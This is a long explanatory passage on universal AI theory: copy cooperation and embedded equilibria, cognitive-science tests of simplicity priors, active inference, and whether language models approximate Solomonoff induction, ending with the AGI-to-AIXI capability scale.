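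Repeated play can provide evidence that two agents are copies. Suppose two copies start with s = 1/1000 and care only about the current round. At first both defect. Each matching round doubles the odds that they are copies, because a copy always matches, while an opponent who flips a coin matches half the time. After nine rounds s is about 34 per cent, and after ten it is about 51 per cent, so both cooperate from the eleventh round.

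This works less well if the players also consider an unrelated opponent that always defects, because such an opponent would explain a long run of mutual defection just as well. Meulemans and colleagues analysed such a case with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Let m be the prior probability that an unrelated opponent would keep defecting for ever against a defector. Two copies eventually cooperate if the probability they initially assign to being copies exceeds m/(1 + m), and otherwise they defect for ever. If m is 0.1, the threshold is 1/11. "Always defect" is a very short program, so a prior that favours simplicity may make m large enough that the copies never cooperate.

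### Embedded equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Meulemans and colleagues drop the assumption that the others would stay the same. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, which may link its choice to the others' choices, and those beliefs agree with what happens. An embedded equilibrium also requires the agents to share a rule for how the others' behaviour would differ if one agent acted differently.

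Two copies that both cooperate are in an embedded equilibrium if the rule is that copies always make the same choice, because each compares a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection. If the rule instead holds the other's choice fixed, the definition gives ordinary Nash equilibria, and mutual cooperation is not one of them.

Embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria in repeated games with known payoffs. If they also share the same mixture, they converge to approximate embedded equilibria. But once both agents always cooperate, neither tests its belief about what would happen if it defected.

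Subjective embedded equilibrium is a much weaker concept when agents don't know how rewards arise. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which those policies form such an equilibrium. These beliefs work like the dogmatic prior. An embedded agent is perhaps more vulnerable to them, because it can treat its own action as evidence that the world is bad even if the action does no harm.

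### Does the choice have to cause the match?

The calculation with q follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theorists object that only an action's effects should count, and one player's choice doesn't affect the other's. If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 5 instead of 3, and if the other defects, it brings 1 instead of 0. So if the other cooperates with a probability p that doesn't depend on the first player's choice, defecting is better by 1 + p on average, however similar the players are. On this view, cooperating because it is evidence that one's copy will cooperate is like avoiding the doctor because people who see doctors are more often ill.

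Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal reasoning treats a choice as an intervention from outside the system. This is correct for an engineer adjusting a machine, but an embedded agent's deliberation is a process inside its universe. If two agents deliberate in the same way, a calculation that holds one agent's choice fixed while varying the other's discards information and makes worse predictions.

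This reply is persuasive for exact copies with the same inputs and no randomness, because one can't get 5 while the other gets 0. Two copies get 3 each if they reason evidentially and 1 each if they reason causally. A causal theorist can accept these figures and still maintain that they show only which kind of agent it is better to be, and that defecting is rational once the game has begun.

For agents that are similar but not identical, whether to cooperate depends on q, the probability that their choices match. An agent that cooperates because it overestimates the similarity gets 0 if the other defects. Meulemans and colleagues expect similarity to matter in practice because many AI agents run on the same underlying models. But two copies of a model with different instructions and histories may not match in the five cases out of seven needed to justify cooperation, and the theory doesn't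 give the value of q.

An agent can also cooperate for the wrong reason. If an agent with separate beliefs about itself and its environment gives enough weight to the hypothesis that the environment copies its moves, it will cooperate with its twin just as an embedded agent does. But it will believe that its choice causes the twin's. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't always show which kind of reasoning an agent uses.

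### What remains idealised

The agents in these proofs need an oracle that no computer can provide, and they must all use the same one because two reflective oracles can give different answers to borderline queries. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that sharing an oracle gives the agents consistency that was computed in advance. Real agents would have to reach that consistency by interacting, and nobody has shown how they could do so in general.

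A practical agent would also have to approximate exact Bayesian updating, and its hypotheses would probably lack a grain of truth. Nobody knows whether its predictions of other agents would then get slightly worse or fail badly. The framework does not explain how an agent that is part of its world could safely change its own program or goals and be confident that its successor would still pursue what it wanted.

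## Does the theory describe how people think?

No brain could run AIXI, but people might still come close to solving the problem it defines. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and what counts as the right answer. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. A cash register and a child can both add 2 and 9, so they match at the computational level. But if the child counts up from 2, adding 9 takes longer than adding 3, which suggests that the child and the register use different algorithms.

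AIXI is a computational-level theory, and it has a mixed record as a description of people at that level. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) note in *Resource-rational analysis* that people come close to the statistical ideal in perception and in controlling their movements, but systematically violate the rules of logic, probability and expected utility when they reason and decide. Psychologists have therefore mostly borrowed and tested parts of the theory, such as its preference for simplicity.

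### A preference for short descriptions

Infinitely many patterns fit any finite set of observations, yet people usually settle on one quickly. In *Simplicity* (2003), Chater and Vitányi developed a proposal by the physicist Ernst Mach that the mind should, and does, choose the pattern that gives the shortest description of the data. The description must be enough to reconstruct the data, so it includes both the pattern and any details the pattern doesn't cover.

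One example comes from vision. A thin ellipse in the visual field could be a thin ellipse seen face-on or a much larger one tilted steeply away from the viewer. Both explain the image, and the shapes are equally simple, but people see the first. The steep interpretation has to specify the angle more precisely, because a small change in a steep tilt alters the image more. Tilting a face-on ellipse by 5 degrees shrinks its image by only 0.4 per cent, whereas tilting one from 80 to 85 degrees halves its image. Each doubling of precision adds one bit to the description.

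Concept learning gives more direct evidence. Suppose eight objects differ in colour (red or blue), shape (circle or square) and size (large or small). The rule "red" covers four of them, and so does "red circle or blue square", but the second rule is longer and people take longer to learn it. Chater and Vitányi report that the length of the shortest rule defining a concept closely predicts how fast people learn it. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* likewise finds that people's success depends heavily on a concept's complexity, although most theories in the field assume that learners just store examples.

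Chater and Vitányi acknowledge two obstacles to testing the simplicity principle. People may prefer the simplest pattern they can find but fail to find the simplest one there is. Description length also depends on how the mind represents things, which psychologists dispute. This is the reference-machine problem, and it is serious here because the stimuli in experiments are short. The principle is also hard to distinguish from Bayesian inference, the main rival account of perception, because a probability p corresponds to a description of −log₂ p bits. Researchers can test the principle if they fix the description language in advance. Evidence that people learn concepts with long descriptions as easily as those with short ones would then count against it.

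### How complex are the sequences people make up?

Gauvrit, Zenil and colleagues (2017) used algorithmic complexity to measure behavior in *Human behavioral complexity peaks at age 25*. They had 3,429 people aged 4 to 91 do five short tasks on a website. The participants invented the results of 12 coin tosses and 10 rolls of a die, guessed 10 cards from a shuffled pack with five symbols, pointed 10 times at one of nine circles, and blackened cells in a three-by-three grid. The instructions for every task except the card guessing were to make the result look random.

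Because K is incomputable, Gauvrit and colleagues estimated it from earlier work in which researchers had run huge numbers of small Turing machines and counted how often each short string came out. A string that makes up one in 1,024 of the outputs has an estimated complexity of 10 bits, and one that makes up one in a million has about 20 bits. This method applies Solomonoff's coin-flip definition of the prior to machines small enough to run. The scores were then rescaled so that the average for all possible strings of the same kind was 0.

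Average complexity rose through childhood to a peak at about 25, declined slowly until about 60 and then fell faster. People became slower between 25 and 60, so they may have kept up the quality of their answers by taking more time. But age explained only about 2 per cent of the differences between people, so it is a poor predictor of any one person's complexity. The study compared people of different ages at one time, so it can't fully separate ageing from differences between generations.

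A sequence can get a high complexity score without being close to random. In *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences*, Angelike and Musch (2024) asked 830 people for 200 random digits each and compared the results with digits from atmospheric noise. The same kind of complexity measure distinguished the two sources about nine times in ten, but the human sequences scored higher than the truly random ones. People avoid repeating a digit, even though repetitions occur fairly often by chance. The peak at 25 may therefore partly reflect how strongly people avoid repetition. Neither study tests whether the mind estimates complexity.

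### Learning as writing programs

Solomonoff's hypotheses are programs, and some cognitive scientists think human concepts are too. According to the language-of-thought hypothesis, people build thoughts by combining symbols according to fixed rules, much as programmers build programs. This would explain how someone who understands "circle" and "square" can immediately imagine a circle of squares.

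In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum applied the idea to handwriting. Their model represents a character as a small program that draws it. The program sets the number of strokes, builds each from a library of short pen movements, specifies how the strokes connect, and adds the variation found in human handwriting. The model learned the library and the typical variation from 30 alphabets. Given one image of an unfamiliar character, the model searches for programs that could have drawn it, then checks how well those programs explain other images.

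In the main test, people and machines saw one new character and had to find another example of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet.

| Learner | Errors |
|---|---|
| Program-learning model | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Neural network designed for this task | 8.0% |
| Program-learning model without learned expectations about variation | 11.0% |
| Standard image-recognition network | 13.5% |
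| Program-learning model restricted to a single stroke | 14.0% |
| Random guessing | 95% |

The model could also draw new examples of a character it had seen once. Judges trying to tell its drawings from people's were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When Lake and colleagues cut the training from 30 alphabets to five, the model's errors rose only to about 4 per cent, while the standard network's rose to more than 22 per cent.

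These results show that a suitable prior over programs is enough for human-level learning from one example. They are weaker evidence that people have such a prior, because the researchers built in the knowledge that characters consist of pen strokes. The neural networks also date from 2015, so their scores don't show what later ones can do.

Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues looked for the programs more directly in *Symbols and mental programs* (2022). In one experiment, a dot visited the eight corners of an octagon in various orders, and people had to reproduce the order. Eight locations are more than most people can hold in memory, and participants made errors on over half of the irregular sequences, but they did much better on zigzags and squares. Dehaene and colleagues explain this with a small language of rotations, reflections and repetitions, in which a zigzag is roughly "reflect, move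 the starting point by one, and do this four times". The length of the shortest program in this language predicted how hard each sequence was. Preschool children and Amazonian adults with little schooling also used the regularities.

A simpler version of the language worked for sequences of 16 sounds. For instance, AABBABABAABBABAB has the short description "two pairs, then A and B alternating for four sounds, and all of that twice". Program length in this language was a better predictor of how well people noticed a wrong sound than several other measures, including a general estimate of algorithmic complexity. Solomonoff's theory doesn't determine which reference machine to use, but psychologists can try to find out which one people use, and these experiments support a particular one.

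### Are the symbols necessary?

Dehaene and colleagues think such languages set humans apart from other animals. They showed people and baboons six four-sided shapes, five alike except for size and rotation, and had them touch the odd one out. People did much better when the five were squares or rectangles than when they were irregular. Baboons learned the task but did no better with regular shapes. A model that listed symbolic properties, such as right angles and parallel sides, matched the results of educated adults, while an image-recognition network matched those of the baboons. Preschoolers and adults without schooling fell in between, and a mixture of the two models described their results best.

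Later work with neural networks weakens the argument that only a symbolic model can produce the human bias toward geometric regularity. *Relational Constraints On Neural Networks Reproduce Human Biases towards Abstract Geometric Regularity* (2023) reproduced the bias in networks trained to attend to relations between objects. *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks* (2024) reports similar behaviour in large networks already trained on other data.

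The two kinds of explanation may be compatible. In *Hey Pentti, We Did It!*, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025) built a version of the programming language Lisp in which every symbol and expression is a long list of numbers, spread out like activity across many brain cells. The system can combine two lists into a third and then recover both from it, using a memory of known symbols. A program at the algorithmic level can therefore run on something that resembles a neural network at the implementation level, though this doesn't show that brains work that way.

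The hypothesis also makes the riskier prediction that the complexity of "a circle of squares" is the sum of the complexities of a circle, a square and the operation that combines them. Dehaene and colleagues found that the time people took to memorise and recognise shapes followed this rule. The case for mental programs would be much weaker if the rule failed for new combinations, or if a neural network without a language for such programs predicted people's errors better for both shapes and sequences.

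In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In most of the experiments, it predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. Centaur is a useful standard for theories of behaviour, because a theory that predicts much worse must be missing some regularity. But Centaur has billions of parameters, and its success doesn't show which algorithm people use.

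### Active inference

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, tries to explain perception and action with a single quantity, called free energy. Suppose an agent observes *o*, and q is its current belief about the hidden state of the world. Then

free energy = KL divergence of q from the correct posterior − log₂ P(o)

The second term, called the surprise, is the log loss of the agent's model on the observation. Free energy is never lower than the surprise, and the two are equal when q is the correct posterior. An agent that lowers its free energy by changing its beliefs therefore approximates Bayes' rule.

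For example, a driver thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the road ahead is blocked. She then sees brake lights, which have a 90 per cent chance of appearing if the road is blocked and a 10 per cent chance if it is clear. If she keeps her old belief, her free energy is 2.69 bits. If she raises the probability of a blocked road to the correct 69 per cent, it falls to 1.94 bits, which is the surprise of seeing the lights.

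To choose actions, the agent estimates the free energy it should expect under each plan. It describes its goals as probabilities, with preferred outcomes counting as more probable. In the usual form,

expected free energy = −(expected information gain) − (expected log-probability of the outcomes under the agent's preferences)

and the agent favours plans that make this low. An obvious objection is that an agent that dislikes surprise should sit in a dark room, where nothing happens. Friston's answer is that most animals don't prefer dark, empty rooms, so staying in one would count as surprising. This answer works, but it leaves the preferences to do most of the explaining.

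The information term makes this agent explore differently from AIXI. In the earlier gambling machine example, the safe arm pays 0.5, and the risky arm either always pays 1 (with probability 0.3) or always pays 0. With one pull left, AIXI takes the safe arm. The active-inference agent values learning what the risky arm pays at 0.88 bits, whether or not the knowledge is useful. If its preferences make a reward of 1 twice as probable as a reward of 0, with 0.5 halfway between on the log scale, the safe arm is worth 0.5 bits and the risky arm 0.3 + 0.88 = 1.18 bits, so it pulls the risky arm. If the ratio is 64 instead of 2, the safe arm is worth 3.0 bits and the risky arm 2.68, so it pulls the safe arm.

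Even with this kind of curiosity, AIXI tends not to test possibilities to which it assigns a very low probability. If an arm has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being good, the expected information gain from trying it is only about 0.01 bits.

If people never gave up anything for information that couldn't affect their later choices, the bonus for information would be wrong as a description of them. People do give something up to learn the answers to trivia questions. But a defender of AIXI's framework could say that satisfied curiosity is itself a reward, so this result doesn't decide between the theories. Friston regards the free-energy principle itself as a mathematical principle that experiments can't refute, though they can refute particular models whose preferences are fixed in advance.

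### Biases that save time

Resource rationality, the approach that Lieder and Griffiths recommend, applies Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality to people. Instead of asking for the best possible answer, it looks for

best method = arg max(h) [expected utility of the result − expected cost of the thinking]

where h ranges over the methods a brain can carry out. Like Ortega and Braun's theory it charges for thought, but the price is for time and mental effort instead of information. Nor do people have to solve this equation, which would cost more effort than it saved. Lieder and Griffiths expect evolution and learning to have found good methods already.

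One bias that follows from this is anchoring, the tendency of numerical estimates to stay too close to a first guess. Someone estimating the temperature at which water boils on Mount Everest may start from 100 °C and adjust downwards, but not far enough. Stopping early may be sensible. Suppose someone's first guess is 32 units too high and each adjustment halves the error. They lose one point for each unit of error and three for each adjustment. The first three adjustments reduce the loss from error by 16, 8 and 4 points, so they are worth making. The fourth would reduce it by only 2, so it is best to stop with an answer 4 units too high. If they lose six points for each adjustment, it is best to stop after two, with an answer 8 units too high.

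In the full model, adjustments are partly random, but it still predicts that people will adjust less when time is penalized more heavily and more when errors are. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys varied the two penalties separately in two experiments and found both effects, whether people made the first guess themselves or received it from the experimenter. This explanation of anchoring would have failed if adjustment had not responded to the penalties.

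Other results fit less well. In one set of planning tasks, people earned about 86 per cent of the best possible score, which weighed the quality of their decisions against the time spent, but they followed the best strategy only about 55 per cent of the time. When people judge which way most of the dots in a set are moving, they gather more evidence than is worth their time. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they present the approach as a method for building models rather than a finished theory of the mind.

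### Can an optimal model ever be wrong?

Critics object that a modeller who can choose the prior, the goals and the costs can make almost any behaviour look optimal. This is close to a theorem for AIXI, since Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors can make the agent follow almost any computable policy. Costs are just as flexible. In the anchoring example, an answer 8 units too high fits a cost of six points per adjustment, but also a cost of three if each unit of error costs only half a point. Under Lieder and Griffiths's procedure, modellers revise their assumptions about the problem or the mind when a prediction fails. That is normal in science, but the data that guided the revisions can't also serve as a test of the revised model.

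Computers are making good fits easier to get. In *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained one network that can fit any of 14.6 billion variants of three kinds of decision model. It reproduced the main patterns in data from three real experiments, though it was less accurate for slow responses. They warn that fitting a model doesn't show that its assumptions are adequate. The best safeguard is to estimate a person's costs or priors in one task and use the same values to predict behaviour in another. The anchoring experiments provide some of this protection, because the experimenters set the costs themselves.

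A second criticism is that the theories place intelligence only inside the head. A fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of gaze changes steadily, without calculating where the ball will land. Someone who can't multiply large numbers mentally can do it with a pencil and a method learned at school. In AIXI's equation, the legs and the pencil would be part of the environment. This is consistent but doesn't explain how people come to rely on them. Culture also shapes the priors. The mixed results of unschooled adults in the odd-one-out task suggest that education strengthens the symbolic strategy, even if it doesn't create it. Researchers can study people blind from birth to find out whether the effect depends on sight, and Sablé-Meyer includes this group in his work on geometric shapes in *Dissecting the Language of Thought Hypothesis across Marr's Levels*.

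Evolution has also made human minds specialised. People find it far easier to recognise a friend's face in poor light than to multiply seven-digit numbers, although a program for multiplication is short and one for recognising the face is probably very long. Dehaene and colleagues propose that people have several mental languages, each with its own basic symbols. Their brain scans support this, since following a geometric sequence activated areas involved in mathematics but not the classical language areas. Some people who lose their grasp of grammar after brain damage can also still do algebra. Such specialisation is compatible with the g factor, which doesn't require a single mechanism in each person, but it is evidence against the idea that people apply one general measure of simplicity to everything. A defender of that idea could choose a reference machine with faces, numbers and shapes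 built in, but then most of the explanation would lie in the choice of machine.

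## Does the theory explain why trained language models are so general?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters step by step to lower its log loss on a huge collection of text. Pretraining doesn't cover translation, programming or arithmetic separately, but the resulting network can do all three, and it can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

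Universal prediction offers an explanation. A network that predicts well enough on many different sources has to behave like a Bayesian mixture over them, and if the sources are varied enough, this mixture approaches Solomonoff's. The first claim is solid, but the second depends on assumptions that nobody has confirmed for real language models.

### Why low log loss produces a Bayesian mixture

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads nine times in ten, and the other lands heads one time in ten. To make each training sequence, someone draws a coin and tosses it many times without recording which kind it is. Of the sequences that begin with heads, nine in ten come from the first kind, so the second toss is also heads with frequency 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Predicting a second heads with probability 82 per cent therefore gives the lowest average log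 loss, and Bayes' rule gives the same probability. After three heads in a row, the best prediction is 89.9 per cent.

The same holds for any collection of sources. The mixture that weights each source by its share of the training sequences has the lowest average log loss, and any other predictor's loss exceeds it by the KL divergence between the two. Perfect training would therefore produce this mixture, with those shares as its prior. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, but its predictions still adapt as the context grows, because the mixture's do. Researchers call this in-context learning. Solomonoff's error limit also applies, so if a source supplied one training sequence in a million, the perfectly trained network's total squared error on it is at most ln(1,000,000), or about 14.

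Real networks can come close to this in simple cases. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on tosses of coins whose biases were spread evenly between 0 and 1. They gave it 32 tosses, five of them heads, let it continue the sequence many times, and calculated the share of heads in each completed sequence. The shares were spread much as Bayes' rule requires, around an average of about 18 per cent. When the network started from an empty prompt, the shares were spread evenly, like the biases in the training data, so it had learned the prior as well as how to update it.

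### Learning from random programs

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) moves from an ordinary mixture to Solomonoff's by using random programs as the sources. If the programs could have any length and run forever, their outputs would be samples from Solomonoff's prior, by its coin-flip definition. The predictor with the lowest log loss would then be Solomonoff's, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1.

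In practice, Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote the programs in a variant of BF, the language used in Legg and Veness's AIQ test. They stopped each program after 1,000 steps and cut its output at 256 symbols. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so it helps to sample some more often than others. They proved that the mixture stays universal under mild conditions, chiefly that the sampling rule is computable and gives every possible beginning of a program a nonzero probability. For their language, such a rule raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137.

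They compared five architectures, each in three sizes: a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time; an LSTM, a recurrent network with a better memory; two recurrent networks with added external storage; and a transformer. They also trained these networks on two other kinds of data. In the first, each bit depended on a variable number of recent bits. Context-tree weighting, the method inside MC-AIXI-CTW, gives the exact Bayesian mixture for such data. The large transformer matched that mixture, and the large LSTM came very close. This is the most convincing result because the correct answer was known. The second kind of data came from 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and the large transformer did best on these by a clear margin.

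Nobody can compute the correct answer for the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used a loose upper limit on the loss, based on the length of the program that had produced each sequence. All the networks had losses below this limit, and larger networks generally did better.

Transfer to other data was modest. Transformers that had seen only random programs showed a small gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks, while LSTMs transferred best to the sources that depend on recent bits. The transformers trained on those two kinds of data performed badly on sequences four times as long as those in training. Solomonoff's method has no such limit, so these networks had learned something narrower. The proof that training converges to Solomonoff's method assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent the mixture, and a training method that finds it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the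 last two assumptions unrealistic.

Tim Genewein, Jordi Grau-Moya and others returned to the subject in a 2026 review, *Algorithmic compression via pretrained neural networks*. According to Li and Teng, the review treats training on log loss as learning to compress data by approximating Bayesian prediction over the processes that might have produced the data. It also names a major open problem, extending the theory to networks that have not been trained to the optimum.

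### What Wan and Mei prove and what they assume

Wan and Mei (2025) make a stronger claim in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. They argue that training ordinary language models approximates Solomonoff's prior, and that next-token prediction approximates his method of induction.

They turn a trained model into a family of programs. The model can compress a text x to about as many bits as its total log loss on x. A program that contains the compressed text, the number of decoding steps and a random seed can restore x and let the model continue it. Each seed gives a different program, and summing 2^(−program length) over all seeds gives M̄(x), which is one part of the sum that defines Solomonoff's M(x).

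| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| M̄(x) is no larger than M(x) | Follows from the construction |
| Lower log loss on x makes M̄(x) larger | Follows from the coding method |
| M̄ gives back the model's own next-token probabilities | Derived approximately, for long contexts |
| M̄ is close to M | Assumed |
| The model's predictions are close to Solomonoff's | Depends on that assumption |

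The assumption can fail badly. Suppose a model predicts the digits of π no better than chance. It then needs about 3.3 million bits to encode a million digits, so M̄ is smaller than 2^(−3,300,000). If some program of 2,000 bits prints π, M is at least 2^(−2,000). M̄ is a valid lower limit here, but it gives almost no information about M. The forecasts also differ, since the model gives the correct next digit a probability of one in ten, while M gives it a probability close to one.

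The construction would work for any computable predictor, including an ordinary file compressor, so the inequality isn't specific to language models. Wan and Mei also build the model's parameters into the reference machine, where they no longer count towards program length. Their largest model has 8 billion parameters, which take up 128 billion bits at 16 bits each. The invariance theorem allows this, but it guarantees very little about any realistic text when the interpreter is that long.

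Wan and Mei tested one practical consequence by varying which ten labelled examples they put in a prompt. Models were more accurate when they had assigned the examples' correct labels a low probability rather than a high one. This held in all twelve combinations of model and task, with gains from 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. But this is weak evidence for Solomonoff's prior, because almost any account of learning predicts that a learner gains more from examples it gets wrong.

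In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) accept the construction but reject the conclusion. They point out that log loss contains no term that favours short programs. A perfect learner reproduces the distribution of its training data, whatever that is, so any preference for simplicity must come from the data, the architecture or the training method.

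They also report tests of 26 language models with up to 35 billion parameters, using sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Their standard was a mixture that gives a weight of 0.10 to a simple frequency-counting predictor. By dominance, such a mixture can never trail that predictor by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 digits, every language model trailed the predictor by more than this limit on its worst sequence. The best model trailed by 4.5 bits and the median model by 36.5. On sequences of up to 256 digits, the deficit levelled off at roughly 7 to 13 bits for three of the models and kept growing for three others.

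These results are evidence against a close match between the models and the reference mixture, but weaker evidence against the general idea. The weight of 0.10 was a choice, and a universal mixture could easily give frequency counting a weight of 2^(−10), which would allow a deficit of 10 bits. The tests also left out any probability a model gave to tokens other than the three digits, which was as much as 83 per cent for one model. Zenil and colleagues favour a rival approach that searches explicitly through small programs, and their models were much smaller than the strongest current ones.

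### A small average error can hide a large one

No real network reaches the lowest possible loss. Li and Teng worked out what happens if training stops when the loss, summed over a whole sequence, is still η bits above that minimum. The extra squared error, averaged over tasks by their training weights, is at most η × ln 2. On a single task of weight w, however, it can be of the order of η/w. With η = 0.01 and w = 2^(−20), the extra error is at most about 0.007 on average but can be roughly 10,000 on the rare task, where a perfect mixture's total error would be at most about 14.

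It is easy to construct an example of this gap. Suppose the rare task always begins with a string that has a probability of about 2^(−20) in the training data, and we replace the perfect mixture's predictions for the 10,000 symbols after this string with 50/50 predictions. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, but only in about one training sequence in a million, so the average loss per sequence rises by less than 0.01 bits. On the rare task itself, each replacement adds a squared error of 1/2 if the correct symbol was certain, for a total of about 5,000.

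With a universal prior, w is about 2^(−K), so each extra bit of complexity can double the error. Li and Teng prove that infinitely many computable environments allow errors of this size. They suggest this may help explain why models do well on broad benchmarks but can fail on unusual tasks. The theorem shows that such failures are possible, but it doesn't show that gradient descent produces them. No one can measure η for a language model, because the ideal mixture for human text is unknown.

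One remedy is for developers to devote a share λ of training to an important family of rare tasks. The limit then depends on λ instead of the family's original rarity. With λ = 0.01 and η still at 0.01, the average error on those tasks is at most about 9 more than that of a perfect predictor built only for them. Li and Teng apply the same reasoning to fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on a narrower set of tasks. Mixing in some of the original data limits how much the model's average performance on the old tasks can decline.

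### Planning makes rare errors more dangerous

These limits assume that the model only predicts. Suwandi studied agents that use a learned model to choose actions. Their choices influence which of the model's predictions matter. If an agent takes actions that were rare in the training data, the model's error on those actions can be large even when its training loss is low.

Let κ be the largest factor by which any history is more likely under the agent's policy than under the policy that produced the data. The extra error can then grow to the order of κη/w. For example, if one user in a million has an unusual file format and the data include the command "delete" only one time in a thousand, only about one training case in a billion is relevant to the predictions an agent relies on when it deletes files in that format. In the earlier example, a κ of 1,000 would raise the possible error from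 about 10,000 to about 10 million, provided the episode is long enough.

The two penalties don't always multiply. If nothing in the history reveals which task the agent faces until after the last prediction, the task's rarity adds no penalty and only κ matters. For the penalties to multiply in the example, the agent would have to recognise the file format before the predictions in question, though it could do so after the rare action.

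A planner can also favour the very actions that the model is wrong about. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent makes a series of two-way choices and then receives a reward of 1 or 0. Every series earns a 1 half the time, except for one that earns it a quarter of the time. The model predicts three-quarters for that one. With 20 choices, random training data contain the exceptional series about once in a million episodes, so the mistake adds less than a millionth of a bit to the average loss. But the planner always picks that series, because the model rates it highest, and so earns half the average reward that any other series would give.

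Adding tasks doesn't solve this problem if the data always come from the same behaviour. Developers need data from different actions, or a way to keep the agent out of situations that the data cover poorly. Suwandi shows that for rewards between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's predicted value is at most the probability of entering such a situation plus a term that grows with the square root of η. Suwandi cautions that these are worst-case limits and don't explain how any trained network behaves.

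### Other explanations of generality

Human text might be general enough to explain the result without a universal prior. It contains translations beside originals, answers after questions, and programs beside descriptions of what they do. A network could be an excellent Bayesian mixture over such sources with a prior that reflects what people write about, not the lengths of programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that human text matches human tasks much better than their random programs do. Li and Teng's results fit this account equally well, because they hold for any prior. This account is probably the simplest explanation of why language models are good at the tasks people care about, but it doesn't explain how they handle patterns that nobody has written down.

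The biases of networks and gradient descent may fill part of that gap. Suppose a network trains on draws from 1,000 urns, each with its own mix of coloured balls. It can get the lowest training loss by memorising the 1,000 mixes and working out which urn is in use. A network that estimates the mix from the draws alone has a slightly higher training loss but predicts much better on a new urn. In similar experiments, transformers memorise when there are few training tasks but use the general method when there are many, even though memorising would still give a lower loss. With an intermediate number of tasks, some learn the general method first and gradually switch to memorising. Aswadi and colleagues reproduced both effects by examining the distributions over tasks that the networks had learned.

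This is a serious problem for any explanation that relies on log loss alone, since the networks generalise because they don't reach the optimum. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite evidence that networks favour simple functions even before training, which would fit a Solomonoff-style account. But this preference would then come from the architecture, and no theorem connects the preference with 2^(−K).

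Reinforcement learning after pretraining is a third possible explanation. Developers reward models for correct answers, working programs and completed tasks, and none of the theorems about log loss covers this phase. Zenil and colleagues compared three versions of each of two models: one after pretraining only, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason. They scored each version on a scale where 0 means that its loss depends on the length of the rule behind a sequence, as it does for a program-weighted mixture, and 1 means that it doesn't. The first model's versions scored 0.06, 0.07 and 0.11, and the second's scored 0.14, 0.20 and 0.20. The later training hardly changed how these models predicted digits. The test didn't measure planning or the completion of long tasks, so it gives little reason to doubt that later training helps with those.

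### Which observation would favour universal prediction?

Zenil and colleagues propose comparing sequences that are equally regular by ordinary statistical measures but come from programs of different lengths. For example, two sequences might contain the same proportions of short blocks, but one comes from a 30-bit program and the other from a 60-bit program. Both programs should run quickly, and neither should produce pseudorandom output, which efficient learners can't predict. Neither pattern should be common in text, and the researchers should choose the programming language in advance so that nobody can pick one afterwards to fit the results.

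If language models approximate Solomonoff's method, a model should lose about 30 bits more on the second sequence before it learns the pattern, give or take a constant. This would support the universal account if it held for many such pairs, in models of different architectures with only pretraining, and if the match became closer as the models' loss fell. If models learned familiar patterns more easily whatever their program length, that would suggest the preference comes from human text. A preference that changed with the architecture would suggest that it comes from the biases of networks, and one that appeared only after reinforcement learning would suggest that it comes from that phase of training.

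Existing results don't settle whether the theory explains why trained language models are so general. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that their networks' errors rose with program length, but long programs were also rarer in the training data, so any good predictor would have shown the same pattern. Zenil and colleagues found that one family of models moved towards the program-weighted mixture as size increased, with its score on their scale falling from 1.42 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.08 at 27 billion, while another family moved away from it. When they put a space after each digit, the first family's shift towards the mixture between 0.8 and 9 billion parameters disappeared.

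## What does the theory say about how capable AI can become, and how soon?

The theory sets an upper limit on how well any agent can do, and that limit doesn't depend on human abilities. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level come from trends in chips, spending and software, not from the theory.

### From AGI to ASI to AIXI

Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, arrange future AI along the Legg–Hutter scale. AGI comes first, at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) does better than large groups of experts in virtually every field. AIXI is at the far end, because no agent can score higher. DeepMind's AlphaGo is superhuman but doesn't count as an ASI, because it can only play Go.

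One proposed benchmark for ASI is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The technology is fixed because experts with unlimited tools could build an ASI and have it solve the problem.

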